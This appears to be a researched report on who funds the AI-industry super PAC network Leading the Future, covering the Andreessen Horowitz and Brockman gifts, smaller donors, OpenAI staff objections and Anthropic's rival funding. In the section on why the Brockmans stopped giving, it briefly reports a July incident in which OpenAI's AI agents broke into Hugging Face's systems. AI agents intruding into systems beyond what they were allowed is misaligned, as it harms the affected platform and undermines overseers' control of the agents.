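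Leading the Future resembles Fairshake more in structure than in funding. Most of Fairshake's money came from companies that the new rules would govern directly. Coinbase, the largest of them, supplied 36% of Fairshake's money, and Andreessen and Horowitz supplied about 26%. Their firm has provided most of Leading the Future's disclosed money, and no large AI developer has given as a company. This makes it harder for Leading the Future to claim to speak for much of its industry, as Fairshake reasonably could.

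The two groups have also spent their money differently. In 2026 Fairshake spent another $55 million against Brown, who was running for the Senate again, while Leading the Future's whole network spent $37.6 million across 50 races, by Citation Needed's count. A week before the election, Sledge found that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told him the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout."

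Claypool's explanation is plausible. Few voters had strong feelings about cryptocurrency rules in 2024, so a candidate could give way on them without losing many votes. AI affects people's jobs and electricity bills, so a candidate may lose more votes by accepting the industry's help than the ads can win. The partisan balance is similar, though. Fairshake spent nearly twice as much supporting Republicans as Democrats, and Leading the Future's network has spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. All of the network's $8.2 million in opposition spending was against Bores, a Democrat.

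Public Citizen groups both organizations among what it polemically calls "corporate supremacist" super PACs. Its report *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026) points out that companies can also give through nonprofits and business associations that don't name their donors, so actual corporate election spending is higher than the public reports show.

### The second $25 million and the firm's share

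A16Z Capital Management paid Leading the Future another $25 million on February 11, 2026, and the super PAC again attributed half to each founder. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) credited the payment to the two men, while Axios named both the firm and its founders.

The committee didn't urgently need the money in February, since it would still have had about $26 million at the end of March without it. Taking the gift so early is consistent with the Fairshake approach, in which a large reserve is useful even unspent, because candidates know about it. By summer the committee was using the gift to pay for campaigns. Without it, the $31.5 million balance Axios reported for the end of June would have been about $6.5 million.

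Citation Needed lists no later gift from the firm, so the firm's total remains $50 million, or 65.9% of the network's disclosed donor money. Greg Brockman's decision not to give a second $25 million made the network more dependent on the firm, whose share would otherwise have been just under half.

The firm or its founders may have given more through a nonprofit. In September 2026, Moore reported that a "dark money" group backed by Andreessen and OpenAI's president said it had $50 million for campaigns supporting data centers, starting in three battleground states. The description fits Build American AI. If the group is part of the super PAC's network and received the $50 million from outside that network, the firm's share of all the money could be between 40% and 79%, depending on how much of the $50 million came from Andreessen and Horowitz.

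## The $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million in September 2025, three weeks after Andreessen Horowitz gave the same amount. The firm later gave another $25 million. The Brockmans had also promised a second $25 million but never paid it, and in June 2026 Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that the couple had no plans to give more. Their gift is the main reason people call the group "OpenAI-backed," a description OpenAI rejects.

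### Four payments of $12.5 million

Leading the Future's year-end report lists $12.5 million from Greg Brockman and $12.5 million from Anna Brockman, both dated September 12, 2025. Greg's entry gives his employer as OpenAI and his occupation as president and co-founder. Anna's gives no employer or occupation, and both entries lack an address. FEC rules allow such gaps if the committee asked for the details when it sought the gift and followed up at least once. The committee could almost certainly have reached a couple who had just given it $25 million, so the Brockmans probably preferred to keep their home address out of a public record.

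Because of the gap in Anna's entry, anyone who searches FEC records for donors employed by OpenAI will find Greg's $12.5 million but miss hers.

The couple gained no legal advantage from splitting the gift, since super PACs can accept any amount from one person. They also split their other large donation of the period, each giving $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* (2026). The four payments totaled $50 million in 2025.

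Brockman's largest previous donation was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy. The couple's $25 million donation to MAGA Inc. made up about a quarter of the $102 million the group raised in the second half of 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* lists the next-largest donors as the exchange Crypto.com, with $20 million, and the private equity investor Konstantin Sokolov, with $11 million.

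Other OpenAI executives gave far less that year. Chief executive Sam Altman's largest contribution was $7,000 to a fund for Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap gave $3,500 to a Republican congressman's campaign. These small donations suggest that OpenAI's leaders were not running a joint effort to fund politicians.

### Brockman's reasons

Brockman discussed both donations in an interview with WIRED in early 2026. He presented himself as an apolitical founder and said he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*. He said the most important thing was getting the technology right and "making that benefit everyone." Attack of the Fanboy's summary of the interview adds that he wanted to shape AI policy rather than help a party,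 and linked the donations to OpenAI's mission.

Greg Brockman was right about public opinion. In a Pew poll from September 2025, the month he donated, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, and only 10% were more excited than concerned about AI.

But a super PAC is an odd way to make AI more popular. Its ads tell people whom to vote for, and a candidate can win with its help without making anyone like AI more. The money makes more sense as protection against strict rules, which friendly politicians may resist even when voters want them. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, is the part that tries to change minds about AI. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* (2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the Brockmans had never donated to the nonprofit. But some of their money may have reached it, since the lead committee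 sent it $500,000 in October 2025, and the couple had supplied about half of the committee's funds.

If the spokesperson was right, the couple were also not the source of the undisclosed millions that Build American AI seems to have raised.

The MAGA Inc. gift partly fits Brockman's explanation. The Decoder points out that the AI industry stood to gain from the Trump administration's promise of lighter regulation and its plan to regulate AI nationally instead of state by state. Leading the Future wants much the same from Congress. Brockman may have cared only about AI, but MAGA Inc. supports Trump as a whole, so he couldn't restrict his support to that issue. When WIRED asked him about two people whom federal agents had killed in Minnesota that January, he answered that AI was "a uniting technology," which Gizmodo dismissed as public relations.

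### The promised second half

Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, according to Stan. In February 2026, the group told The New York Times that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter. The Brockmans gave nothing in the first or second quarter.

By mid-April, the quarterly filing showed that the money was late, but not whether it was still coming, because neither a delayed gift nor a canceled one appears in an FEC report. Brockman gave a hint in a May interview, when he said he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

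### Objections inside OpenAI

Many at OpenAI were unhappy about the first gift. The Wall Street Journal later reported that employees criticized it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. One employee told Transformer that staff pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC at a tense meeting in May 2026. Staff were also disappointed with OpenAI's own lobbying, especially its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

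On May 28, Brockman publicly denied that OpenAI was funding Leading the Future and said the money had come from him and his wife. Four days later, OpenAI published a fuller statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for employees that day, according to Lovely's Semafor article *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026).

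The post made four claims that matter here:

- OpenAI had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign.
- The Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity.
- OpenAI did not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations."
- "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

OpenAI also wrote that groups working on AI policy should not use astroturfing (disguising a paid campaign as ordinary people's opinions). Within days, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

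Some of the critics welcomed the post. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with it and disliked "a lot of things I've heard about LTF." Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, was pleased that employees could now show it to congressional staff. That helps employees who want to argue for stronger rules without lawmakers assuming that their employer is paying for the other side.

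In a Slack message to staff about ten days after the post, Brockman said he felt terrible that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction. He wrote that the couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time."

### Employees fund the other side

Some OpenAI employees also funded opposition to the group. In *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, Fearn (2026) wrote in July, following a report in WIRED, that seven of them had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC for candidates who favor stricter safety rules for leading AI companies. Its organizers set it up partly to counter the network Brockman was funding.

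The employees' contributions were less even than press accounts of them pooling their money suggest. Research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe gave $200,000, while Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe gave $5,000 each. The remaining donors were due to appear in later filings. The total is therefore weak evidence of a broad revolt, though it shows that one engineer felt strongly.

Cerón Uribe gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that spent about $2.48 million supporting Alex Bores, Leading the Future's main target. He also gave $28,000 directly to Bores and two other congressional candidates, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. He told WIRED that his four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

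Donations to the candidates themselves better show how widely employees shared his view, because the law caps what one person can give to a candidate. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave Bores, Wiener and Rutinel about $220,000 in total, and no single donor could legally have given most of that.

The employees' money mattered far more to Guardrails Alliance than it would have to Leading the Future. Two OpenAI workers had supplied $205,000, more than a quarter of the $741,777.63 the smaller group had raised by June 30, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The Brockmans' single gift to Leading the Future was still more than 100 times as large as everything the seven employees had given to its rival.

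Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, took the donations as a warning from people who see the technology's risks up close. She was also encouraged that the employees evidently felt able to oppose their leaders in public. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which campaigns for more disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that executives' personal contributions "can pose a serious risk to a company." He wants boards to consider that risk when such giving overlaps with the company's interests, as it does here.

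### Why the Brockmans stopped

The decision became public on September 30, 2026, more than three months after Brockman told staff, when The New York Times reported it and quoted the Slack message. The Wall Street Journal also reported that he had backed out. Representatives of the Brockmans and Leading the Future declined to comment to the Times.

Guardrails Alliance said pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind. It has an obvious interest in that explanation, but his own message partly supports the claim, since the only reason he gave was the effect on OpenAI and its staff.

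Staff pressure is a good explanation for Brockman's decision in June to stop giving, but a weaker one for why the money was already late, because the first-quarter deadline passed on March 31, weeks before the tense staff meeting. He may have had doubts about how the group was spending his first $25 million, as his remark in May suggests, or he may simply have been slow to pay.

Events after June can't explain the decision, because they came after the Slack message. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, describes the decision in the context of growing public anger at AI and data centers. She mentions a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a September open letter from about 100 Democratic campaign staffers. Brockman's words "at this time" left him free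 to change his mind again, and these events may have discouraged him from doing so.

Outdated figures also kept circulating because of the long silence. In mid-July, Fearn still described the couple as halfway through a $50 million commitment. The watchdog Revolving Door Project lists at least $50 million as already donated to Leading the Future, but half of the $50 million the Brockmans gave to super PACs in 2025 went to MAGA Inc.

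### Is Leading the Future "OpenAI-backed"?

The label is accurate in the sense that OpenAI's president paid for much of the group and another senior executive helped at the start. There is no good evidence that OpenAI itself paid. Whether OpenAI has influenced the group is harder to settle.

When the super PAC launched in August 2025, Fortune named Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz as its backers and did not name OpenAI. By June 2026, Fortune (2026) was describing the New York race as a battle between companies like Anthropic, which want widespread regulation, and companies like OpenAI, which want more freedom. This shorthand can give readers the impression that OpenAI had paid for one of the two sides.

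#### Who paid

The FEC filings list no payment from OpenAI to any of the network's super PACs, which is strong evidence that the company did not fund them, because super PACs must name their donors. OpenAI could have reimbursed Brockman, but federal law prohibits giving in another person's name, and nobody has produced evidence that the company did so. OpenAI's denial is therefore consistent with the public record on the super PACs.

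The filings can't show whether OpenAI gave to the nonprofit, Build American AI. In a June post, OpenAI denied giving to super PACs, candidates and campaigns, but didn't mention nonprofits. A spokesperson later told Transformer that neither OpenAI nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that no part of the network had ever received OpenAI money.

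The nonprofit's director, Nathan Leamer, had given a different answer on May 3, when he told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them." He later referred to "corporate funders" who "all have a say."

Leamer's messages are the best evidence that OpenAI paid, since a director should know where his budget comes from. But he also said that Leading the Future funds Build American AI, so he may have been describing the super PAC's donors and using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. The lead committee had four donors on its 2025 report if Greg and Anna are counted separately, though that may be a coincidence. Shorthand seems more likely than false denials from both OpenAI and Leading the Future, but ruling out a payment would require the nonprofit's private records.

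#### Lehane's role

Chris Lehane is the strongest link between OpenAI and the group's creation. The Wall Street Journal reported that he took part in early conversations about founding it. The launch followed talks between him and Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz. Lehane had earlier helped launch the cryptocurrency group Fairshake.

Transformer reported that he and others advised on setting up the super PACs and Build American AI. It also reported that people in AI policy believe he chose Josh Vlasto as one of the group's two leaders. OpenAI and Leading the Future didn't deny this when asked, but that is only weak evidence that it's true.

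OpenAI confirms that people setting up the super PAC consulted Lehane, and says he has no current involvement. Lehane told WIRED that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way." Even by these accounts, Lehane, the executive in charge of OpenAI's political work, helped with the group's creation and advised its second-largest donor. Brockman can give his own money in a personal capacity, but it is harder to see how Lehane's advice could have been purely personal when it so closely matched his job.

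Lehane's role therefore contradicts one of OpenAI's statements. In May a company spokesperson said OpenAI had "not provided funding or any support to" the group, but advice from its head of global affairs is surely a kind of support. The June post was more careful, saying only that OpenAI "does not direct" the group, in the present tense, which leaves out how the group began. Lehane's early help doesn't show that OpenAI controlled anything afterward, and Hunt says Vlasto and Moffatt make all the decisions.

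#### Influence after the launch

Brockman's disagreement with some of the spending is evidence that he didn't control the group, but he may still have influenced it, since a donor who has promised another $25 million can get attention without giving orders. In his June message, he told staff that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship" on the problem. He may have meant changing the group's direction, or only repairing the damage to OpenAI.

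The group's positions on two prominent laws did move toward OpenAI's that spring. OpenAI dropped its support for the Illinois liability shield and endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315 too, and Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act. Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future's largest donor, also backed the American Innovators Network, which had opposed both measures.

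This is suggestive, particularly because the network was still waiting for Brockman's second payment. But Build American AI endorsed SB 315 only after legislators had passed it, when opposing it would have gained little. Leading the Future may also have had its own reasons for wanting to look less hostile to regulation.

The two organizations still disagreed about important details. On May 28, Build American AI criticized the Illinois bill's requirement for outside audits of advanced models, according to Gizmodo. By September, OpenAI was supporting two federal bills that would require independent audits, Yildirim reported. This difference supports OpenAI's claim, at least as of September, that the group doesn't speak for it.

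#### The president and the investors

Brockman takes an active part in running OpenAI. In August 2026 he told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time there was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. He has a financial interest in the company and, by his own account, gave with its mission in mind, so it is reasonable for employees and voters to connect his politics with OpenAI's. But these ties don't make his gift a company decision, and his wealth isn't proof of where the $25 million came from. Before co-founding OpenAI, he was an early employee and the first chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe.

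Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway have also invested in OpenAI, so Sledge has good grounds for counting the company's investors among the group's backers. But investors don't speak for every company they own shares in, and their stakes don't show that OpenAI asked them to give.

"Backed by OpenAI's president" is only slightly longer than "OpenAI-backed" and doesn't imply that the company paid. An accurate account of the group's founding should also mention Lehane.

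## The smaller gifts from Ron Conway, Joe Lonsdale and Perplexity

The network's other donors in 2025 were the investor Ron Conway, a company belonging to the investor Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Together they gave $850,000. Perplexity gave less than half of the $210,579 that the lead committee earned in bank interest over the same months. But the August 2025 launch announcement named all three as supporters, and reporters have continued to list them beside donors who gave 50 to 250 times as much.

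### Ron Conway's $500,000 for Democratic races

Conway, the founder of the San Francisco investment firm SV Angel, gave $500,000 in his own name. The money reached Think Big on October 21, 2025, eight weeks after Leading the Future launched. He could have given sooner to the lead committee, which had been accepting money since August. Think Big's first report covers the period from October 15, according to NOTUS, so Conway gave within a week of that date. He may well have been waiting for a committee that worked only in Democratic races.

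Conway's gift mattered more to Think Big than its size suggests, because it was the only contribution the group had received when it reported its first ads against Alex Bores, worth about $118,000, on December 10. The lead committee's first $5 million arrived five days later. Unless a vendor ran the ads on credit, Conway paid for the start of the campaign against Bores. He may not have known his money would be used this way, because the network didn't announce Bores as its first target until November.

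Conway has long been a major Democratic donor. *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies* (Gerut, 2024) reports that he had given about $500,000 to two funds connected to Kamala Harris and joined a group of about 100 investors and founders supporting her for president. He had also given $500,000 to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, but broke with it in August 2024.

Conway broke with Fairshake after its network announced $12 million of support for Bernie Moreno, the Republican running against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Conway was about to meet Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, to discuss how Democrats saw digital assets. In an email that Politico obtained, he called the decision a "slap in the face" to Schumer and himself, complained that nobody had warned him, and said he was finished with the group. According to Moore, the recipients included the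 founders of Andreessen Horowitz. A year later, Moore concluded that Conway seemed to have "mended fences" with them for the sake of AI.

Giving to Think Big only partly protects Conway from a repeat. Transformer lists 17 candidates for the committee, all Democrats. But the network's other committees, over which Conway has no evident say, have supported Republicans, spending $5.2 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. A loyal Democrat might also dislike Think Big's own spending, since 43% of its money for or against candidates went on attacking one Democrat, Bores.

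Conway's investments give him a reason to care about AI rules, though not an obvious reason to prefer OpenAI's side. SV Angel was an early investor in many well-known internet companies, and Conway helped arrange Google's first large funding round, according to SV Angel's *Our Founder's Story*. An investor directory published by F4 Fund lists these AI companies among the firm's investments:

- the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral
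- Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters
- Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models
- Cerebras, which makes AI chips

The directory doesn't list the size of each stake or whether SV Angel still holds it. If SV Angel has kept all its stakes, Conway has money in both OpenAI, whose president funds Leading the Future, and Anthropic, which funds the group's main rival. Protecting OpenAI from regulation is therefore a weak explanation for his gift. A general preference for light rules fits his portfolio better, since state chatbot laws threaten a company like Character.AI more than rules for the largest developers do.

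Conway doesn't appear to have explained the gift publicly. His 2024 email is the best clue to his thinking, because it shows that he was trying to win over Democratic leaders and was angry at allies who had made that harder. Paying for ads that help industry-friendly Democrats fits that approach. He had made no second gift to Think Big by mid-October 2026.

### Joe Lonsdale's gift through his company

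Lonsdale Enterprises gave $250,000 to American Mission, the network's committee for Republican races, by the end of 2025. News stories credit the gift to Joe Lonsdale. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people and organizations, links him to the company and lists it as "Lonsdale Enterprises INC." If the company is an ordinary corporation, as "Inc." suggests, American Mission did not have to attribute the gift to him personally, the way the lead committee attributed gifts to Andreessen and Horowitz. Someone searching FEC records for Lonsdale's own contributions could easily miss the gift.

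In coverage of the launch, SiliconANGLE listed Lonsdale under 8VC, the venture capital firm he runs, while Fortune called him a venture capitalist and co-founder of Palantir, the data analysis company. The 8VC label describes his current work better, because he left Palantir's staff in 2009. 8VC has since invested in companies such as Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent. Like Andreessen Horowitz, though with much less money, 8VC profits if young technology companies become very valuable.

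Of the three smaller donors, Lonsdale has been the most open about his reasons. He told CNBC in November 2025 that AI's promise was at risk from "crazy populists" and "a patchwork of just really intense stuff they are doing," as quoted in Wright's February 2026 CNN story, *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*.

Some of those populists are in Lonsdale's party. Wright describes a loose coalition that wants states to keep their power over AI, from the Republicans Ron DeSantis and Steve Bannon to Senator Bernie Sanders. A donor who wants one national law therefore has good reason to spend in Republican primaries, where a candidate's view on state power is still open to influence.

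American Mission also suits Lonsdale's politics. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, he reportedly helped set up America PAC, a pro-Trump group that became the main vehicle for Elon Musk's spending in 2024, and gave it money early on. Fortune (2024) found his donation in FEC records. Citation Needed lists $883,500 in political gifts from Lonsdale and others at 8VC, nearly all to Republicans. The largest recipients include the party's national committee and its Senate campaign committee. Lonsdale has also given much smaller amounts to Democrats, such as $2,000 to the New York congressman Max Rose.

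Chris Gober, the first candidate American Mission backed, was already part of Lonsdale's political circle. Gober is a lawyer for Musk and represented America PAC in 2024, and Moore describes Lonsdale as a confidant of Musk. Citation Needed's list for 8VC also includes $3,500 for Gober's campaign. Lonsdale plausibly liked the choice of Gober, but these connections don't show that he made it or that he gave in order to help Gober. American Mission spent slightly more in 2025 than his company had given, so at least some of that money came from the lead committee.

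Citation Needed still lists $250,000 as the total American Mission has raised from outside the network, so neither Lonsdale nor his company seems to have given it more.

### Did Palantir give anything?

Palantir has given nothing to the network's super PACs, as far as the public record shows. The company sells software that combines and analyzes data for governments and businesses, and it relies on other companies for its large language models (LLMs). Fortune (2026) reported that the US Defense Department has used Anthropic's model, Claude, mainly through Palantir. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," chief executive Alex Karp told the magazine. Palantir would have an obvious interest in national AI rules, which may be why people readily believe it donated.

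The evidence against a Palantir gift is strong. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* lists $50.1 million in corporate gifts to the lead committee through March 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz ($50 million) and Perplexity ($100,000). The affiliates' known outside donors are Conway and Lonsdale Enterprises. Palantir could have given to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, without appearing in any FEC report, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. The company didn't respond to CNN's requests for comment.

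Lonsdale helped found Palantir but doesn't lead it, and the company's current executives gave their money elsewhere. Karp and Peter Thiel, another co-founder, each gave hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2025 to committees aligned with Republican leaders in Congress, Wright reports. CNN had to correct his story to make clear that the executives were not among Leading the Future's donors. Three months later, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) still made the mistake of describing the network's funders as including "the leaders of OpenAI and Palantir."

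The distinction mattered in the Manhattan race because Think Big ran an ad attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software is used by ICE, the federal immigration agency. The narrator said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Bores replied that he had quit over the ICE contract, and that the people behind the ad had made money from it and were spending that money "to lie to New Yorkers."

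Bores was right that the attack was hypocritical, but probably wrong about where the money came from. The network attacked him for having worked at Palantir even though it advertised Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, as a backer. But Lonsdale's company had given to American Mission, which works in Republican races. Think Big paid for the ad, and its donors were Conway and, through the lead committee, Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans and Perplexity.

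Palantir was already a political liability for Democrats. That same week, Senator John Hickenlooper and Representative Jason Crow of Colorado said they would give tens of thousands of dollars to immigrant rights groups to offset past donations from Palantir employees. Think Big used voters' dislike of the company against Bores, whose supporters could respond by pointing to Lonsdale.

### Perplexity, the only AI company on the list

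Perplexity gave the lead committee $100,000 on August 22, 2025, the same day as Andreessen Horowitz's first payment. Leading the Future listed the donor as "Perplex AI Inc.," with an office on Sansome Street in San Francisco. The shortened name is probably a clerical error, since the address is Perplexity's and the group named the company as a supporter three days later. Anyone searching the FEC's records for "Perplexity" may not find the gift.

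Perplexity is the only donor that sells AI. Andreessen Horowitz, Conway and Lonsdale invest in AI companies, and Greg Brockman helps run one but gave as an individual.

Perplexity's main product is a search engine that answers questions in ordinary sentences. It searches the web, passes the relevant pages to a language model and displays the model's answer with links to the sources. The company earns money mainly by selling subscriptions to individuals and companies. In July 2025, a month before its gift, it released Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can carry out tasks such as filling in forms.

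Perplexity depends heavily on other companies' models. In 2025, its paying customers could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also offered its own model, Sonar, which it made by further training Llama, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Adapting an existing model costs far less than training an advanced one from scratch. Perplexity is an AI company, but it doesn't develop the kind of model at the center of the fight over state laws.

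#### What Perplexity could gain from national rules

Perplexity would gain little directly from overriding the best-known state laws. It almost certainly falls below the size thresholds in California and New York, and a search engine doesn't normally do the kind of work Colorado's AI act covered. One national law would still spare Perplexity from following every new state bill on chatbots or AI assistants, some of which could cover Comet.

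The indirect effects are harder to judge. If a state law made OpenAI or Anthropic raise prices or delay a release, it would hurt Perplexity, which is their customer. Perplexity built Sonar on a downloadable model, so it would lose more if developers stopped releasing such models, which Andreessen Horowitz saw as a danger of SB 1047. But rules that burden only the largest developers could help Perplexity slightly, because OpenAI and Google also compete with it in search.

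When Perplexity gave, its biggest legal problem was probably a lawsuit that Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, had filed in October 2024 over the copying of news articles. Copyright is already federal law, so preempting state AI laws would not affect the lawsuit unless Congress also changed the copyright rules.

Perplexity doesn't seem to have explained its gift. A belief in light regulation is enough to explain it, since the company would barely notice the amount. Perplexity also had other reasons to want political allies in Washington. Ten days before the gift, it offered $34.5 billion for Google's Chrome browser while a federal judge was considering whether to make Google sell it. It had also proposed a deal for TikTok's American business, which needed the government's approval. But a super PAC for congressional candidates could hardly help with either deal.

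Transformer lists Perplexity's $100,000 gift as the company's only corporate donation to an AI-related political group as of June 2026. The only employee donation it lists is $100 from a software engineer to Manny Rutinel, a candidate whom OpenAI's safety-minded employees also supported. Axios reported that individual employees of Anthropic and Adobe had given between $1,000 and $100,000 each to an opposing super PAC, so at least one of them gave as much as Perplexity did.

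### What the small gifts added

Without the three gifts, the network would still have reported $50 million for 2025 and could still have paid for all its campaigns, although Think Big might have had to wait for the lead committee's money before attacking Bores.

The clearest effect of these gifts was to lengthen the list of supporters. Conway, Lonsdale and Perplexity were three of the five backers named in the launch announcement, but together they gave 1.7% of the money disclosed for 2025. They added a variety of backers that a larger check from Andreessen Horowitz couldn't have. Conway was a prominent supporter of Harris, Lonsdale was a prominent supporter of Trump, and Perplexity let the group count an AI company among its backers. The group named all three again when it described its main donors in January 2026. Someone who saw only the names could reasonably imagine a much broader coalition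 than the payments show.

The evidence also suggests that Conway and Lonsdale each wanted to help one party's candidates. Each gave to the committee that matched his past donations, although the lead committee would have accepted his money. Perplexity, which has no comparable record, gave to the lead committee and left the choice of party to that committee's leaders.

It is less certain that their choice sent more money to either party's races. The lead committee gave the two affiliates equal amounts through June 2026, so it doesn't seem to have cut Think Big's share at first to offset Conway's gift. But by mid-October it had given Think Big $24.5 million, which with Conway's $500,000 makes almost exactly $25 million. That could be a coincidence. If the lead committee had instead budgeted $25 million for Think Big, Conway's gift only freed $500,000 that the committee could then spend on Republicans.

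The three donors may also have given to send a signal, for example to show politicians that the industry was united or to win goodwill from other investors. Conway and Lonsdale both work in a business where such goodwill helps with future deals, and Conway had a quarrel with Andreessen and Horowitz to repair. But none of the three has described their gifts this way, and there is no good evidence that the gifts changed what any politician or other investor did. If the donors did want to send a signal, they had mostly done so by lending their names to the PAC in August 2025, before Conway had paid anything.

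## AI companies missing from the list

By mid-October 2026, the super PACs Leading the Future, Think Big and American Mission had reported no contributions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia or xAI. Together, these companies train the best-known American AI models, design most of the chips and run much of the computing. Perplexity, which gave $100,000, was the only company selling AI that had contributed.

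Some published totals make the donor list look longer than it is. The day before the election, Koltai (2026) wrote in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that FEC filings show $125 million in funding for the network, but the donors she names gave $75 million. Her figure matches the total reached by counting Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million twice, once under the firm's name and once under its founders' names, and adding the Brockmans' $25 million. It also matches the amount the group said it had raised in 2025, which could lead readers to think the filings had confirmed that claim.

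| Company | Company money for AI-related political groups | Other political money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None known | Its president and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million |
| Anthropic | $40 million to Public First Action in February and July 2026, not for use in elections | Its chief executive gave $1 million to a rival super PAC |
| Meta | $65 million to its own political groups in 2025, of which $25 million came back in July and August 2026 | Employee-funded PAC, lobbying |
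| Google | None confirmed | Employee-funded PAC, lobbying |
| Microsoft | None known | Employee-funded PAC, lobbying |
| Amazon | None known | Employee-funded PAC |
| Nvidia | None known | Gift to the White House ballroom |
| xAI | None known | Its owner, Elon Musk, gave at least $276 million to help Republicans |

The employee-funded PACs are ordinary political action committees, which collect limited donations from a company's staff. They can give a candidate only $5,000 per election, so they can't substitute for a super PAC. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all have one, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*.

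Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* says that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are both funding their own super PACs in Texas and California. Meta's groups are well documented, but the claim about Alphabet needs better support because the article makes it only in passing and gives no amount.

Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX now owns xAI, has given far more than anyone else. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, reports that his gifts to the Republican side since July come to more than three times what all of Leading the Future's donors had given its super PACs. But much of that money went to a group supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas. Musk was trying to help Republicans win in general, and nothing links the money to a position on AI law.

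OpenAI denies giving to any super PAC. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally gave $1 million to President Trump's inaugural fund, and another company he co-founded, Tools for Humanity, gave $5 million to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc. a week before the inauguration, according to the Brennan Center.

### Anthropic's $40 million for the other side

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of OpenAI's closest rivals, gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the 501(c)(4) nonprofit in 2025 to promote stronger AI safeguards. Its three affiliated super PACs are Public First; Jobs and Democracy, which is for Democratic races; and Defending Our Values, which is for Republican races.

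In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed policies it shares with the group, including making AI developers more open about how they manage risks, controlling exports of AI chips, and regulating AI that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Its central dispute with Leading the Future is over preemption. Both want a national framework, but Anthropic opposes letting it override state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards."

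A second $20 million followed on July 21. By then Anthropic (2026) was asking for transparency, independent evaluation of the most powerful models, civil penalties, and a way for governments to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic wrote in February that these policies don't serve its own interests, since they would bring more scrutiny to companies like it. That claim deserves the same skepticism as Andreessen Horowitz's concern for small companies. A developer that already pays for safety testing loses less from a law requiring it than a competitor that doesn't, and limits on chip exports hold back Chinese rivals. Still, a power to block new models could cost Anthropic a great deal, and a company concerned only with profit would be unlikely to propose it.

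#### Money that can't buy election ads

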